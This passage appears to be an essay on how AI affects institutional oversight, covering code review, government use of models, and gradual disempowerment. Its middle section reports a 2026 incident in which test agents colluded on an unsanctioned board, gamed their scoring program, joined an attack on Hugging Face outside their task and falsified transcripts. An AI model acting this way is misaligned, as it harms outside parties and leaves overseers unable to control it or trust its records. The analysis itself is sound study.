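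*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and finds that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. This suggests that they pay less attention, but there are other possible explanations, such as longer code. If an AI tool uses 800 lines where a programmer would have used 400, a reviewer who reads just as carefully and makes the same four comments will have made half as many per line. The study also found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, but found no difference after adjusting for who had contributed them.

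Code written by a model is still ordinary code that anybody with enough time and training can read. Like older software, it can be hard to understand because of its size and history, but it isn't opaque in the way the model itself is. A company could check how well its engineers understand such code by picking merged changes at random and asking the engineers responsible to explain them.

### Officials and the models they use

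Schliesser thinks language models intensify a problem governments have had for centuries rather than create a new kind of problem. Governments already use auditors and specialists to manage the opacity of their own bureaucracies. Courts also help by settling disputed facts, such as which property deed is valid. In his view, this explains why judges have been so critical of lawyers' mistakes with AI. False claims in court records damage an institution that people use to correct errors elsewhere.

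According to Schliesser, AI makes the problem worse. A model may replace a step that people could inspect, and the organisation may then redesign the rest of its work around the model. The organisation will need new checks, which bring in more staff, rules and perhaps more models. People may also lose the skills to run those checks, because they no longer do the work themselves. Schliesser expects this growth to meet limits, such as the falling returns that Tainter described.

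He is most worried that it will be harder to learn from failure. If investigators can't be sure why a model produced the output that contributed to an accident, they will have trouble knowing what to change.

Suppose a housing office receives 100,000 applications a year. A model summarises each file and an official decides. The office refuses one family because the summary left out a child's illness. Investigators can easily find the omission by comparing the summary with the file. But unless they know why it happened, they can't tell whether the model leaves out illness in general, or only when a doctor's letter comes last in a long file. Running the model again on a few hundred files that mention illness would probably reveal a common fault, but it could easily miss one that depends on a rare combination of details.

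Schliesser cites George Smith, a philosopher who was also a specialist in turbine failures. Smith noted that after an air crash, a possible cause can be worth guarding against simply because nobody can rule it out. An office that treated its AI model the same way would have to restrict it severely, because there is so much that nobody can rule out.

Schliesser says the problem isn't new in kind, but his own example may count as a difference in kind on the coping test. A government that can't trace a model's failure to its cause has lost a method that helped make aviation safer.

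Battistoli suggested in a comment on his essay that the only safeguard might be a parallel human bureaucracy that could take over when the models fail. This would be a very expensive form of slack. It would be cheaper to have officials decide, say, 5 per cent of cases without the model. In the housing office that would be 5,000 applications a year, enough to keep some staff in practice and to show where their decisions differ from those made with the model's help.

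Other people expect AI to make governments easier to control. Dean Ball has written that orders get distorted as they pass down a chain of managers, and that leaders will soon be able to give one order to millions of AI agents, which will carry it out together. In Williamson's model, this would raise the share of an instruction that each level carries out. If that share rose from 90 to 99 per cent, the share left after six levels would rise from 53 to 94 per cent.

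Farrell and Shalizi doubt that this would give leaders what they want. Officials carry out orders, but they also have to choose between conflicting aims. In the 1930s, for example, an American public works agency had to both help the unemployed immediately and stimulate the economy, and no calculation could determine how to trade one off against the other. Perfectly obedient agents would also never depart from a rule for a good local reason, as the district officer did over the fuse box.

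Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to learn to deceive the models, as Chinese officials have deceived their superiors with false growth figures. If leaders use a model to write reports on their subordinates, the subordinates can fill their files with documents that will make its reports more flattering. They may also find that its answers depend on how they phrase a question, and choose the phrasing that suits them. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know whether leaders or subordinates will gain more from this.

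A model may also overlook the information an agency most needs. When American agencies ask for public comments on a proposed rule, a model can quickly sort 50,000 replies into common complaints, but it is less reliable at noticing the single letter that describes a danger nobody had thought of. A good official who reads that letter can use it to improve the rule.

But Farrell and Shalizi also see advantages. Large organisations often don't know what their own staff know. A file in a field office in Nebraska may only make sense next to statistics from Florida, and a model could put them together. Its summary would lose some detail, but without the model, people might never compare the two.

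### Hundreds of agents working together

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, using tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

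OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents started looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and shared what they found. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated parts of theirs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get results that would help the others. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

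OpenAI was relying on modular design, which lets agents be studied one at a time as long as they can't affect each other. Once 1,200 agents shared a board, 719,400 pairs of them could affect each other. Testing a single agent could not have shown what the group would do, because that depended on how the agents interacted.

Investigators still found out a great deal. They had nearly all the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR published its report on 26 August, about six weeks after the period it covered. The investigators could describe who proposed what and when, in more detail than those who studied the Flash Crash could.

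The records had weaknesses, though. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Some messages were missing. There was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The three people could not explain why many of the agents they were studying stopped early on 12 July.

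The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI invited them in, chose the period they would cover and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says that any important removals are noted in the report and that OpenAI was open with the investigators. It also admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings the same day and that some matters remained undisclosed.

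The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour happens again, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, the company could retrain a model without certain data and see whether it still behaves that way. Aviation investigators can't repeat a pilot's training with changes, so in this respect AI incidents could be easier to investigate than crashes. But all this is possible only if the company agrees or a law requires it.

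### Whether institutions still need people

All these examples concern mistakes that people would want to correct. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose the power to correct them, even if no AI system ever attacked anyone. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
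2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to look after them. Votes and laws will also weaken, because people can no longer back them up by refusing to work.
4. Losses in one area will spread to others. For example, companies that earn most of their money without workers can use it to influence governments.

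The argument does not require AI to have goals of its own. Each company could have good reasons to automate, just as each trading firm had good reasons to set its programs to pause, and together their decisions could still produce a result nobody wanted.

The first premise is partly right, but being needed has often given people little protection. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, landowners had more need of the surviving workers. In England wages rose, although parliament tried to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords tied peasants to the land by law over the following centuries. Slave owners also needed the people they enslaved. Being needed seems to help people only when they can refuse to work, which depends on the laws and on whether they can organise.

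Pensioners are a possible counterexample. Employers no longer need their work, but governments in rich democracies treat them well, largely because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections matter only as long as officials, judges and soldiers accept the results, and that all of these are people today. Pensioners also have children and former colleagues who still work.

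Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can collect money without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. This evidence is only limited reassurance about AI, because every oil state has still needed people to run its offices and army.

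Another objection is that people could own shares in the companies that use AI, live on the profits and keep their influence as owners. That would work for shareholders, but everyone else would depend on a government to tax the profits and share them out. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue now comes from personal income taxes and social insurance contributions, mostly on wages. A government that instead collected most of its money from a few AI companies would have strong reasons to please them.

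People who expect AI to be *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what its users want, also ask why users would let themselves lose influence. An honest AI adviser could warn them and help them organise. That would make the loss less likely, but it wouldn't remove competition. A factory owner whose adviser warns that automation will weaken everyone's position may still automate, because otherwise her competitors will undercut her. To avoid this, she and her competitors would need to get a law or an agreement in place while people still had enough influence to do so.

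The argument about soldiers may be the hardest to answer. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite unit to storm the parliament building, and its officers refused. Rulers with automated forces would not have to persuade such officers. Developers could train military models to refuse unlawful orders, but citizens would then have to trust both the developers and tests that the models might recognise as tests.
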